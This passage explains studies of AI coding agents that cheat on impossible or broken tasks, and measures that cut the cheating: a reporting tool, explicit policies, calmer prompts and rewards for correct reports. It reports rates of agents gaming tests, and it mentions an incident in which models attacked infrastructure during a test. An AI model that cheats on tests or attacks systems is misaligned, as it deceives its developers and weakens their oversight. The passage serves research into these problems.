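In Matter's runs, neither model used the reporting tool when it came without the policy. Gomez's original policy covered tests and made-up data but not packages, which may be why it had so little effect until Matter added a rule that named the behaviour. When Gomez's prompt included one sentence against cheating but neither the tool nor the policy, the rate fell only to 16.9%.

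The agent also needs to be able to stop. Under a strict prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench, Qwen3.5-Plus cheated in 3 of 16 runs, but in the other 13 it kept trying until it ran out of steps. When Matter added the reporting tool and ended the run once the model filed a report, the model reported failure in 15 runs and cheated in none.

These measures can fail when other instructions put pressure on the agent. Repo2Run's prompt stresses passing the tests, and a reminder repeats this after every step. Even with the same strict rule and the reporting tool, the agent cheated in 13 of 16 runs. After Matter replaced the prompt with a calmer one and removed the reminder, the agent reported the problem in all 16. For the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT could make its models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same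 test.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat, even when their tasks, rules and tools are the same. With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models Gomez tested stopped cheating, and the 19 remaining cases all came from two Gemini models. One of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, cheated more often with only the tool or only the policy than with neither. The conditions in the simple model therefore leave much of the variation unexplained, as they did among New York's schools. Differences in the models' earlier training probably explain some of it.

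### Rewarding correct reports

None of these experiments rewarded agents for reporting problems. OpenAI listed difficult tasks "without a safe exit" among the causes of the July incident. It is expanding its use of graders that reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. Hochberg regards this reward as essentially the paid report in his model. OpenAI's August announcement of the plan gives no results.

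To reward only correct reports, a developer has to know which tasks are broken. Even ExploitGym's makers could only suspect that some of theirs were. The Accio Team notes in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (2026) that an impossible task can look just like a difficult one when agents score badly on both, so the team accepts a task for training only after a reference run has completed it. A developer could mix tasks verified this way with deliberately broken ones and mark each report right or wrong.

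Agents' reports can also help find broken tasks. In Gomez's study, monitoring what agents wrote as they worked revealed the fault in 38% of runs, and adding their reports raised this to 48%. Of the reports agents filed, 99.4% identified a real fault.

That accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because Gomez offered the tool only on problems that had a real fault to find. Agents solved as many problems with the tool and policy as without them, so they weren't using reports to avoid work. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to flag a task reduced performance relatively little on the original, solvable tasks. In Matter's study, no agent reported the control project, which could be set up honestly, but that project was easy enough for the agents to succeed every time. A reward for reporting would be most likely to produce false reports on solvable tasks that the agent keeps failing,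 and none of these studies offered such a reward on those tasks.
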